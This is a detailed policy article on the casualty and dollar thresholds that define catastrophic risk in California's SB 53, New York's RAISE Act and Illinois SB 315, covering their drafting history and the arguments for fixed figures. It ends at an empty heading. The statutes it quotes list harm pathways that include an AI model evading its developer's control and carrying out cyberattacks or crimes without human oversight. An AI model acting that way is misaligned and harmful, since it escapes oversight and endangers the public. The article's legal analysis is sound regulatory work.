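# Casualty and dollar thresholds for catastrophic harm in AI legislation

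## What the thresholds are and how the laws in force word them

Some laws on artificial intelligence use casualty and dollar thresholds to distinguish catastrophic harm from lesser harm. Three American states have set the same thresholds in statutes on the most capable AI models: California in SB 53, New York in the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois in SB 315. Under all three, a risk is catastrophic if it could lead to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which an AI model behaved in one of three listed ways. California's law has applied since January 1, 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

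A law's severity threshold is the amount of harm at which it draws this line. It consists of a casualty figure and a dollar figure, and meeting either one is enough. The threshold determines which risks a company's duties cover. Whether a company has those duties depends on other numbers in the same laws, for computing power and company revenue.

### The definition in SB 53

California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, gives the act's full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The definition is one long sentence, and nearly every phrase narrows what counts as a catastrophic risk.

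The definition begins with "a foreseeable and material risk", so a catastrophic risk can exist even if nobody dies or loses anything. A company can owe duties because of what its model might do. The act specifies exactly how large the harm must be, but it attaches no probability to "foreseeable" or "material". Whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of 51 deaths qualifies is therefore a matter of judgment.

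The risk must also involve the company's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, and that activity must "materially contribute" to the harm. The listed activities extend well beyond public release. Thieves can steal a stored model, and a company's staff can use one internally for months before customers see it. Material contribution is a looser standard than sole cause, but the act leaves how much looser open to interpretation.

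The casualty threshold is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", so exactly 50 casualties would not meet it. An incident that seriously injured 51 people would, even if nobody died. The act does not define "serious injury".

The dollar threshold is more than one billion dollars in damage to or loss of property. Property may be "tangible or intangible", which includes more than buildings and machines. A separate section, 22757.16, excludes lost value of equity, so a fall in a company's share price after an attack does not count. The casualty and dollar thresholds are separate, so forty serious injuries together with 900 million dollars of damage would meet neither.

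The harm must arise from "a single incident", so ten separate attacks that each seriously injured ten people would not count together as a hundred casualties unless someone could show that they were all part of one incident.

Finally, the incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things. These are the harm pathways:

- giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
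- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", where the act is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The pathways correspond closely to the legislature's findings at the start of the act, which list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as dangers. The second pathway covers only conduct that no human meaningfully supervises, so a criminal who directs a model through a cyberattack step by step probably falls outside it, however large the damage.

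The definition has three exclusions. The first covers risk from information that people could already find, in much the same form, somewhere other than a foundation model (the act's term for a general-purpose AI model). Information that is otherwise available only from a rival's chatbot does not qualify. The second covers the lawful activity of the federal government. The third covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This third exclusion adds little, because the main definition already requires material contribution.

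A risk is catastrophic when it meets all four of these conditions: (a) either more than 50 people could die or suffer serious injury, or more than one billion dollars of property could be damaged or lost; (b) this could happen in one incident; (c) the incident would involve at least one of the three pathways; and (d) no exclusion applies.

### How press reports misstate the figures

Secondary accounts often misstate the thresholds, most commonly by describing the casualty figure as fifty deaths. While California's bill was pending, a News From The States story described incidents contributing to the "deaths of 50 or more people". That wording leaves out the injured and lowers the minimum by one. The lower minimum hardly matters, but leaving out the injured matters a good deal because in many disasters the seriously injured outnumber the dead. A reader who thinks only deaths count will take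 the threshold to be much higher than it is.

Other reports misstate the thresholds in different ways. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* referred to the "death or injury of 50 or more people", omitting the word "serious", without which cuts and bruises would count. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quoted only the phrase about serious injury and left out deaths. One press report gave the Illinois dollar figure as $1 million instead of the statute's $1 billion.

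Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gets the structure of the California definition wrong. It presents the definition as a list of things a model could do, with the casualty and dollar figures as the first item and expert-level weapons assistance as the next. Any expert help with a chemical weapon would then be a catastrophic risk, even if the weapon could hurt only five people. The statute requires the weapon pathway and the figures together. This is the most misleading of the errors because it makes the law seem to cover much more than it does.

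### Which models and companies the laws cover

A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes the original training run and later work such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under 10^26 by splitting training into stages. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output, and can be adapted to many different tasks. A system that only predicts the weather would not qualify, however much computing power went into it.

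A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or has started a training run intended to pass 10^26 operations. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. Wharton summarizes the California law as reaching "the OpenAIs, Anthropics, and Googles" of the industry.

The link between computing power and danger is an assumption. California's legislature acknowledged in its SB 53 findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. Without such legislation, a small model that helped someone kill a thousand people would fall outside the act's main duties, because the severity threshold applies only to models above the computing threshold.

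SB 53 contains a second definition of catastrophic risk, in the Labor Code, to protect whistleblowers. It has the same figures and pathways as the first but refers to foundation models instead of frontier models. The law can therefore protect a safety employee at a frontier developer who makes a disclosure about one of the company's smaller models.

### What the laws require of companies

These laws mainly require disclosure. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of those risks, and about every three months it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish more basic information about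 each new model, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and report *critical safety incidents* to the state. The definition of these incidents depends only partly on the severity threshold. California and Illinois also forbid retaliation against safety staff who report dangers. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

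None of the three laws requires a state official to approve a model before its release, and none makes a company pay for a catastrophe itself. The main civil penalties apply when a company fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. California's maximum is one million dollars per violation, a thousandth of the dollar figure in the definition. In all three states, the clauses that set these penalties cover only large frontier developers, although frontier developers with less revenue also have duties.

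So the severity threshold is used mainly before any harm occurs. A company must explain in its framework how it sets its own thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". In practice, its safety staff have to ask whether, say, a model's skill in virology could plausibly lead to more than 50 casualties in one incident, and then decide what to do about it. The statutes specify the size of the harm but let the company choose how to estimate it. A state agency would have to count actual casualties or losses only after something had gone badly wrong.

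### The three laws side by side

New York and Illinois adopted California's definition almost unchanged. The amending bill in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the text New York enacted in 2025, which had a different definition, and replaced it with a new article. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, follows the same wording clause by clause. The table's figures come from the statutes.

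| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 (Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) | RAISE Act, as amended by S. 8828 | SB 315 (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) |
| Date of enactment | September 29, 2025 | Amendment: March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Casualty figure | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | Same | Same |
| Dollar figure | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss, excluding lost equity value | Same | Same |
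| Single-incident rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm pathways | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evasion of control | Same | Same |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services handles registration | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency handles registration |
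| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Sources differ by a day on the date of the Illinois signing. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives July 7, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives July 6. WGLT's report *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) and its photograph of the signing are also dated July 6.

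The main differences between the three states' laws are outside the definition. Illinois is the first state to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year. New York and Illinois require those developers to register and to share the cost of administering the law, which California does not. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while the other two states give them 72 hours. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

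Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common state-level model. Companies can largely use one assessment of catastrophic risk for all three states, but three legislatures would have to act to correct any fault in the definition. More states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same emerging consensus on safety frameworks.

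From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but this requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois require annual agency reports that may recommend changes to any part of the law, including the casualty and dollar thresholds. None of the three acts adjusts the $1 billion threshold for inflation.

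New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and the state has opened registration for large frontier developers. Congress could still override state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply wherever federal law preempts it.

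### Where opinion divides

Some people think the figures are about right, or at least that the law should use a fixed figure. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* credits the catastrophic risk standard with turning abstract debates into a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. Others accept a fixed figure but think these are too low, because they class ordinary disasters as catastrophes, or too high, because they exclude serious harm from AI.

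Another objection is that the definition excludes some harms wherever the threshold is set. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) observes that SB 53 concentrates on catastrophe rather than on more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Lowering the casualty threshold from 50 to 10 would not cover those problems. Others object to using a count at all and would describe severe harm in words. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds legal uncertainty about what that duty covers.

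## How the figures were set and changed, 2024 to 2026

The figures of 50 people and one billion dollars come from California's SB 53, which originally used 100 people. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had carried a stricter bill the year before, SB 1047, which used the phrase "mass casualties" and a figure of 500 million dollars. New York's legislature passed its own law with a threshold of 100 casualties and later lowered it to 50 to match California's. The table gives the figures at each main stage.

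| Date | Text | Casualty figure | Dollar figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 20, 2024 | SB 1047 | "Mass casualties", with no number, for weapons only | At least $500 million, for cyberattacks and crimes by an autonomous model |
| June 18, 2024 | SB 1047 with committee amendments | "Mass casualties", for weapons, cyberattacks and crimes | Same |
| September 3, 2024 | SB 1047, final text | Same | Same, with yearly adjustment for inflation from 2026 |
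| February 27, 2025 | SB 53 | More than 100 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| June 2025 | RAISE Act as passed | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| July 17, 2025 | SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| March 27, 2026 | RAISE Act as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| July 6, 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |

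### SB 1047 and "mass casualties"

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In the version of March 20 the figures were part of the definition of a "hazardous capability", which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on April 2, sets out. A model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to enable one of these harms, and if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model:

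- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- at least 500 million dollars of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least 500 million dollars of damage by a model that autonomously does something that would be a crime if a human did it;
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

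The bill set no number for "mass casualties" and applied the phrase only to weapons. If an autonomous model had killed 200 people but damaged little property, the bill would have covered those deaths only through the catch-all at the end of the list.

This definition could have stopped a company from training a model, even though it relied on a phrase with no agreed minimum level of harm. Before training a model above the computing threshold, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability. If it could not, it had to put safeguards in place, including a way to shut the model down, and it could not start training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

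The committee's summary described the bill's purpose as avoiding "the more catastrophic possibilities about which experts have raised alarms". That is a reason to limit the bill to severe harm, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be 500 million dollars rather than 200 million or two billion.

By June 18 the list of harms had moved to a new heading, "critical harm", which the bill's duties already mentioned. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) gives the new definition. The old heading had covered anything a model could be used to do, even if outside experts had to modify the model first. The new one described outcomes, and the developer's duties depended on whether there was an unreasonable risk of them.

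The dollar threshold stayed at $500 million, but three things had changed since March. Mass casualties now counted for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes as well as for weapons, so a model that caused 200 deaths in either of those ways would be covered. Damage from several related cyberattacks could be added together. Autonomous conduct now had to amount to a serious or violent felony, whereas the March summary had referred to any criminal conduct.

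The Assembly committee defended the bill as prohibiting the use of models "only in extreme cases involving unreasonable risks of mass casualties or massive economic damages". The committee evidently considered 500 million dollars in damage massive. Critics were worried about which developers the bill would cover, so most of the committee's defence concerned the 100 million dollars in computing costs that a model had to exceed before the bill applied to it.

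### The August 2024 amendments and the veto

In August 2024 Wiener accepted a large set of amendments. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which collects the successive versions of the bill, shows that they left "mass casualties" and 500 million dollars as they were. They changed what a company had to do about critical harm and how it answered for it:

- A developer had to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, where earlier drafts had required its safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance".
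- The ban on release applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model *will* cause critical harm. The earlier word was *can*.
- A signed statement of compliance replaced a certification under penalty of perjury, and the Attorney General took over from a proposed new state division.
- Yearly outside audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028.
- A new exclusion removed harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled.

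The final text, also in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), still had no dollar figure in its weapons clause. A radiological device that contaminated a port and caused a billion dollars of damage but injured few people would not have met that clause, and a regulator would have had to argue that the harm was of "comparable severity" under the catch-all. Summaries tended to omit this detail. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, described critical harm as mass casualties or incidents causing $500 million or more in damages, which is a fair summary of the cyberattack and crime clauses but wrongly applies the dollar figure to the weapons clause.

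Under the final text, the state would have adjusted the dollar figure every year from January 1, 2026, in line with the California Consumer Price Index, to the nearest 100 dollars. Three percent inflation would have raised 500 million dollars to 515 million after one year. SB 53 has no such clause.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he criticised the cost and computing power thresholds that decided which models the bill covered. He did not discuss what "mass casualties" meant or whether 500 million dollars was the right amount. He agreed with Wiener about the danger, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" in a passage that the Assembly's privacy committee later quoted. But he rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Wiener's next bill doubled the dollar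 figure, although nothing in the message required this.

### SB 53 restarts at 100 people and one billion dollars

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, as little more than a statement of intent to legislate. The first version with figures followed on February 27, according to the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) and the texts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). It defined a "critical risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a foundation model "will result in" more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or in over $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property".

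The February text of SB 53 replaced SB 1047's "mass casualties" with a number, counted the seriously injured alongside the dead, and doubled the dollar figure. It also dropped the catch-all for harms of comparable severity, so a harm below both figures fell outside the definition. Under SB 1047, a regulator could have argued that an attack with 60 casualties was severe enough to qualify.

The figures also had a much narrower use than before. At this stage SB 53 would have protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on April 8, describes protections for employees who report "critical risks" and a duty on developers to let them report anonymously. The definition of critical risk determined which warnings earned legal protection but did not restrict what a company could train or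 release. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 on May 28.

After the veto, Newsom set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to draw up principles for regulating the most capable models. The group based its advice on modelling, past cases and other evidence. SB 53 was meant to carry out those recommendations, but the bill's first figures, 100 people and one billion dollars, cannot have come from the group's final report. They had been in the bill since February 2025, and the group published the report that June. The report's discussion of thresholds concerns which developers and models a law should cover.

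By July 8 Wiener had turned SB 53 into a transparency bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a July 16 hearing, records the new definition. "Critical risk" had become "catastrophic risk", and the model now had to "materially contribute" to the harm, which is easier to show than the earlier "result in". The casualties or damage had to arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" involving a dangerous capability. The figures were the same as in February. Wiener had written them to decide which employees could safely speak up, and they now also determined which risks the largest AI companies would have to assess and publicly disclose.

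The committee's synopsis said these risks would result in "more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage". This omits serious injury, a mistake newspapers also made later, although the full definition appears correctly on the next page. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* correctly gave the threshold at the time as the death or serious injury of more than 100 people.

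### The change from 100 to 50

The casualty figure probably fell from 100 to 50 on July 17, 2025, the day after the committee's hearing. The committee's analysis has 100. The amended bill of September 2 has 50 and does not mark the number as a change from the previous version. LegiScan lists only one set of amendments between the analysis and that version, on July 17.

The same amendments changed the definition to cover "damage to, or loss of, property" instead of damage to "rights in money or property". In the list of crimes that a model might commit with limited human intervention, they replaced a general reference to serious or violent felonies with murder and assault, alongside extortion and theft.

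The committee's summary of its July amendments has seven items:

1. Developers must include capability thresholds in their safety protocols and transparency reports.
2. The definition of a large developer gains a revenue test of 100 million dollars.
3. Developers must disclose whether they can shut down a model under their control.
4. They must report imminent threats within 24 hours.
5. The Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of incident and whistleblower reports.
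6. Developers must undergo yearly outside audits from 2030.
7. The bill's enforcement provisions become more detailed.

The summary gives reasons for some of the changes, but not for halving the casualty figure. The revenue test was meant to avoid burdening smaller startups, and the audits carried out a recommendation of the working group.

The lower casualty figure may have been meant to strengthen the bill. The committee described the package that included it in those terms, and the lower figure covers risks of between 51 and 100 casualties that the earlier text left out. Someone on the committee or among the bill's sponsors (the advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) may have asked for it for that reason. But this is a guess, and it would not explain why the new number was 50 rather than 25 or 75.

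### Same figures, fewer harms

Amendments in September 2025 kept the figures at 50 people and one billion dollars but cut some of the surrounding text. The amendments of September 2 removed the audits and raised the revenue test from 100 million dollars to 500 million. The amendments of September 5 cut parts of the definition of catastrophic risk, and three of those cuts made the figures harder to reach.

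The first change removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct", leaving only "a single incident". A series of connected attacks could no longer count as one incident just because the same people had planned them all.

The second change narrowed the coverage of cyberattacks. Until September 5, the bill covered models that could "conduct or assist in" one. The new text, like the enacted law, covered only cyberattacks a model carried out without human supervision. SB 1047 had been broader on this point too, since it counted a model that gave a human precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure.

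The third excluded any loss in the value of equity from the dollar figure.

Suppose a criminal gang used a model to help it break into two hundred hospitals over a month, destroying a total of $1.2 billion worth of equipment and data. On September 4 this would have fitted the definition well, because the model assisted in cyberattacks and the gang had one scheme. On September 6 it would probably have failed to meet the definition, both because humans directed the attacks and because each break-in looks like its own incident. The dollar figure was $1 billion on both days, but the new definition was arguably the largest change to the severity threshold in the bill's history.

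The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave a reason for this round of changes in *SB 53* (2025), its second analysis of the bill, dated September 11. It wrote that the bill "has since been narrowed in several significant ways" to address opponents' concerns, and it listed thirteen changes. They include the exclusion for equity losses, the "narrowing and refining" of various definitions, and a cut in the maximum penalty from 10 million dollars to 1 million. The list does not separately mention the removal of "scheme, or course of conduct", which plausibly belongs with the narrowed definitions.

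The casualty figure is also missing from the committee's list of concessions to the bill's opponents. This is weak evidence about the change from 100 to 50, which made the bill stricter and so would not have been listed as a concession. The omission does suggest that industry did not win a return to 100, if it asked for one. At this point, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations wanted further amendments, and the AI company Anthropic supported it.

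Adam Billen spoke in favour of the final September text at a hearing, pointing to its new transparency requirements for smaller developers and its closer match with the working group's recommendations, according to CalMatters' transcript. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on September 12, the Senate agreed to the changes by 29 to 8 the next day, and Newsom signed it on September 29.

### New York and Illinois take over California's wording

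New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about a month before SB 53's casualty threshold dropped to 50. The act used SB 1047's term, "critical harm", and defined it as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least one billion dollars of damage to rights in money or property. SB 53's figures were then the same, except that it required more than 100 casualties. SB 53 had also contained the unusual phrase "rights in money or property" since February, so it is likely that one set of drafters worked from the other's text or that both used a common source.

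Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it early in the new year, an arrangement known in New York as a chapter amendment. The March 2026 amendment replaced the act's definition with California's, which roughly halved the casualty figure and added the single-incident rule. A single disaster with 60 casualties now met the threshold, but a series of separate attacks that together injured 120 people, which could have counted under the original wording, no longer did.

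Hochul gave a public reason for the package as a whole. When she signed the act, she presented it as building on California's framework and giving the country's leading technology states a common benchmark. That is an argument for matching California's figure, whatever it was. If SB 53 had stayed at 100, New York could have kept its own casualty figure and changed only the wording.

Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Its text is close to California's, which suggests the same wish for uniformity, though no legislator gave that as the reason for the Illinois figures. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, kept the older term "critical harm".

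### Which reasons are on record

The legislative documents explain fairly well why these bills focus on severe harm, why the September 2025 text became narrower, and why New York changed its approach. They contain much less about why the specific numbers were chosen. None of the committee summaries from 2024 and 2025 gives a reason for the $500 million threshold, the increase to $1 billion, or the thresholds of 100 and 50 casualties.

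Some of the changes have plausible explanations. Giving "mass casualties" a number made the law easier to apply, because a company assessing risks in advance needs to know how much harm counts. The higher dollar figure fits the direction of SB 53, which the Assembly committee called "light-touch" and narrower than its predecessor. These explanations cover the direction of the changes but not their size. Drafters may have chosen 100 and $1 billion because they are round numbers.

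It also seems unlikely that anyone derived one figure from the other. At 100 casualties and one billion dollars, the definition equated one death or serious injury with 10 million dollars of damage. When the casualty figure fell to 50 and the dollar figure stayed the same, that ratio doubled to 20 million dollars. If the drafters had started from a view about how much property damage is as bad as a given number of casualties, they would have had to change both figures or revise that view within a few months. The committee's summary did not mention the change in the casualty figure.

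The dollar figure doubled between the two California bills, but what it covered also changed. SB 1047's $500 million threshold covered "damage" without further limits, and only for cyberattacks and crimes by a model. SB 53's $1 billion threshold covers damage to or loss of property, excluding equity losses, and applies to weapons as well. The threshold for a cyberattack therefore more than doubled in effect, while a weapon that contaminated a port could now meet the threshold through property damage alone.

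Three states now use the same figures. The shared threshold of 50 people comes from a single amendment made in the California legislature in July 2025. New York's legislature first voted for different figures, then dropped them for the sake of a common standard.

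## The case for a fixed number of casualties and dollars

Supporters of these laws have defended the use of a number more than the particular number chosen. During the New York Assembly's 2025 debate on the RAISE Act, whose casualty figure was then 100, Assembly member Jake Blumencranz asked whether the law would treat an AI system that brought down a plane with 87 passengers differently from one that brought down a plane with 110. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, answered that existing liability law already dealt with harm after the fact, and that the figure was meant to show developers what kind of extreme event to plan and test for. Blumencranz called the figure "a little arbitrary", and Bores agreed that picking any number means making a choice.

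Bores could concede this without losing much, because most arguments for a fixed figure support 100 as well as they support 50. They don't show whether either number is the right size.

### Fair notice

A company should be able to tell in advance what a law requires of it. If the law says "mass casualties," the company's lawyers have to guess whether 20 deaths are enough, and a threshold of "more than 50 people" removes that doubt. This argument is strong only if doubt about the size of the harm is a large part of what makes such a law hard to follow.

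Vagueness was a common complaint about SB 1047. The startup accelerator Y Combinator warned that the bill's terms would be "fodder for judges". In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) replied that he had tried to make the language as tight and clear as possible and invited the firm to suggest better wording. He added that the bill's liability was narrower and clearer than existing tort law, under which any injured party can sue the developer of a model of any size.

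Wiener defended the computing threshold of 10^26 operations as a clear way to exclude models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. He made no such argument for the $500 million threshold, and "mass casualties" had no number attached. The notice argument was first made about which models a law covers, and it fits that question better than it fits the severity threshold.

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must consider three things when it reviews the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer: whether a company can tell before training that a definition covers it, how complex the question is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Computing power and revenue do well on all three, since a company can count its operations and read its accounts. For casualties, a company has to estimate the harm from an event that has not happened. The figure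 of 50 defines what it must estimate, but the company still cannot be sure that a regulator will accept the estimate.

### Keeping ordinary disputes out

The sponsors' favourite argument is that the figure confines the law to extreme events. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of SB 1047's sponsors, said the bill made companies test for an "extraordinarily narrow subset of extreme risks", according to Transformer's *Wiener*. A New York State Senate release likewise said the RAISE Act, which Andrew Gounardes sponsored in that chamber, focused on the most urgent and severe risks.

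Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, objected to this focus in a 2024 letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. She wrote that SB 1047 was skewed towards hypothetical dangers and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener answered in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that California's legislature usually takes proposals one at a time. He listed nine other bills on subjects including political deepfakes, automated decisions and AI-generated child abuse images, and said that about 30 of the session's 50 or more AI bills were still pending. His defence depends on those other bills passing, because a narrow law leaves a gap if they fail.

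Another argument for fixed thresholds was that they would keep officials from stretching the law. One critic of SB 1047 imagined Governor Newsom, furious about a false image made with the chatbot Grok, telling the Attorney General to treat it as a catastrophe. A defender of the bill replied that the state would have to show a weapon of mass destruction, mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and that no court would accept a misleading picture as any of these. The critic answered that the bill also had a catch-all for "other grave harms" of comparable severity. He also thought a state board could discourage lawful output by issuing guidance, without going to court.

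The critic was right about the catch-all, because a clause with no numerical threshold restores much of the discretion that the thresholds in the other clauses remove. SB 53 has no such clause, so the argument works better for SB 53 than for the bill it was first used to defend.

Even in SB 53, though, the definition excludes speech and bias mainly through its list of harm pathways. A false political image fits none of them, so it would fall outside the definition even if it cost the economy ten billion dollars. The casualty and dollar figures exclude small events within the pathways. Theft by an unsupervised model is on the list, so without a minimum amount the definition would cover an unsupervised chatbot that tricked one pensioner out of 300 dollars.

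Bores relied on this combination in *The RAISE Act*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. The host, Nathan Labenz, said that about 100 people die on American roads each day. Bores replied that the bill counted only deaths from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct that is already a crime, and that 100 such deaths are not something people see every day.

### Limiting what officials can decide

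If a statute sets the number, only the legislature can change it. An agency under political pressure after a frightening incident cannot lower the threshold to 15 casualties. Legislators also kept control over which developers SB 53 covers. An earlier version let the Attorney General adjust this by regulation, but the September 2025 amendments replaced that power with yearly recommendations to the legislature, according to the Assembly privacy committee.

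This argument assumes that officials would otherwise use their discretion to broaden the meaning of catastrophe. SB 53 gives them little reason to, because most of the violations it penalises do not depend on a casualty count. Their discretion lies in deciding whether a document is adequate, whether a statement was misleading and how large a penalty to seek. Courts must also construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours a broad reading of every undefined phrase around the figures.

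Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that the AI company Anthropic requested the amendment to SB 1047 that let the Attorney General sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. Even after that change, Fortune (2024) reported, Anthropic told Newsom that it still worried about overly broad enforcement, though it thought the bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms.

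The severity threshold would not have settled that worry. The Assembly privacy committee's later summary of SB 1047 included death, bodily harm and property damage, with no minimum, among the harms that exposed a developer to penalties, so a company that broke the bill's rules could apparently have faced a penalty over a single death.

### Agreement among states

Companies dislike having to follow a different rule in each state. Bores learned how much this matters from an earlier bill, which stopped employers from claiming inventions that tech workers made in their own time. He copied California's rule exactly. He told The Cognitive Revolution that technology companies supported the bill, even though it restricted them, because an identical rule meant no additional work. He would still prefer one national rule, and wrote in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that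 Congress should create federal standards and that states must act until it does.

A number is in one respect easier for states to share than a phrase, because any mismatch is obvious. New York's threshold was 100 casualties and California's was 50, until one amendment removed the difference. If two states both wrote "mass casualties," their laws would look uniform even as their courts gradually came to interpret the phrase differently.

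Even with a fixed number, courts in three states may disagree about what counts as a serious injury, a single incident or a material risk. A federal figure could also differ from the states' figure. The Department of Technology must align the definitions it reviews with federal ones where that suits the act's purposes, but it does not review the definition of catastrophic risk.

Other parts of SB 53 promote uniformity independently of the figures. The act overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It also lets the state's emergency office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard, if that standard is at least as strict. The sponsors also coordinate directly, and in 2026 Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, the Illinois representative behind that state's law, jointly proposed an agreement among AI companies to pace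 development, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

### A common target for risk assessments

Bores's main argument is about planning. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the board of any public company should be comfortable with a policy of not causing 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. As far as he could tell in 2025, no existing product came near those amounts, so the bill would not restrict anything companies were already doing. He made a similar point to people who favour releasing models openly. Most of them accept that some capability, such as making a powerful biological weapon, should not be publicly available, and he wanted companies to state their limit.

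A shared figure prevents one kind of evasion. Without it, a company could define catastrophe as a million deaths, find that its model posed no such risk, and publish a reassuring report. SB 53 requires the assessment to cover much smaller disasters.

But a target is only useful if companies can tell whether they have hit it. Lofgren objected in her letter that developers had no standardised evaluations to confirm that a system could cause a critical harm. Wiener answered that the federal standards institute NIST had published detailed draft guidance, and that a legislature that waits for complete standards will never legislate. His answer justifies acting early, but it doesn't make companies' results comparable. Each company sets its own capability thresholds, so two of them could test equally capable models, apply the same figure of 50, and reach opposite conclusions. Labenz noted that evaluators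 also often admit that better tools might have drawn out more capability than their tests found.

### An exact harm with an unstated probability

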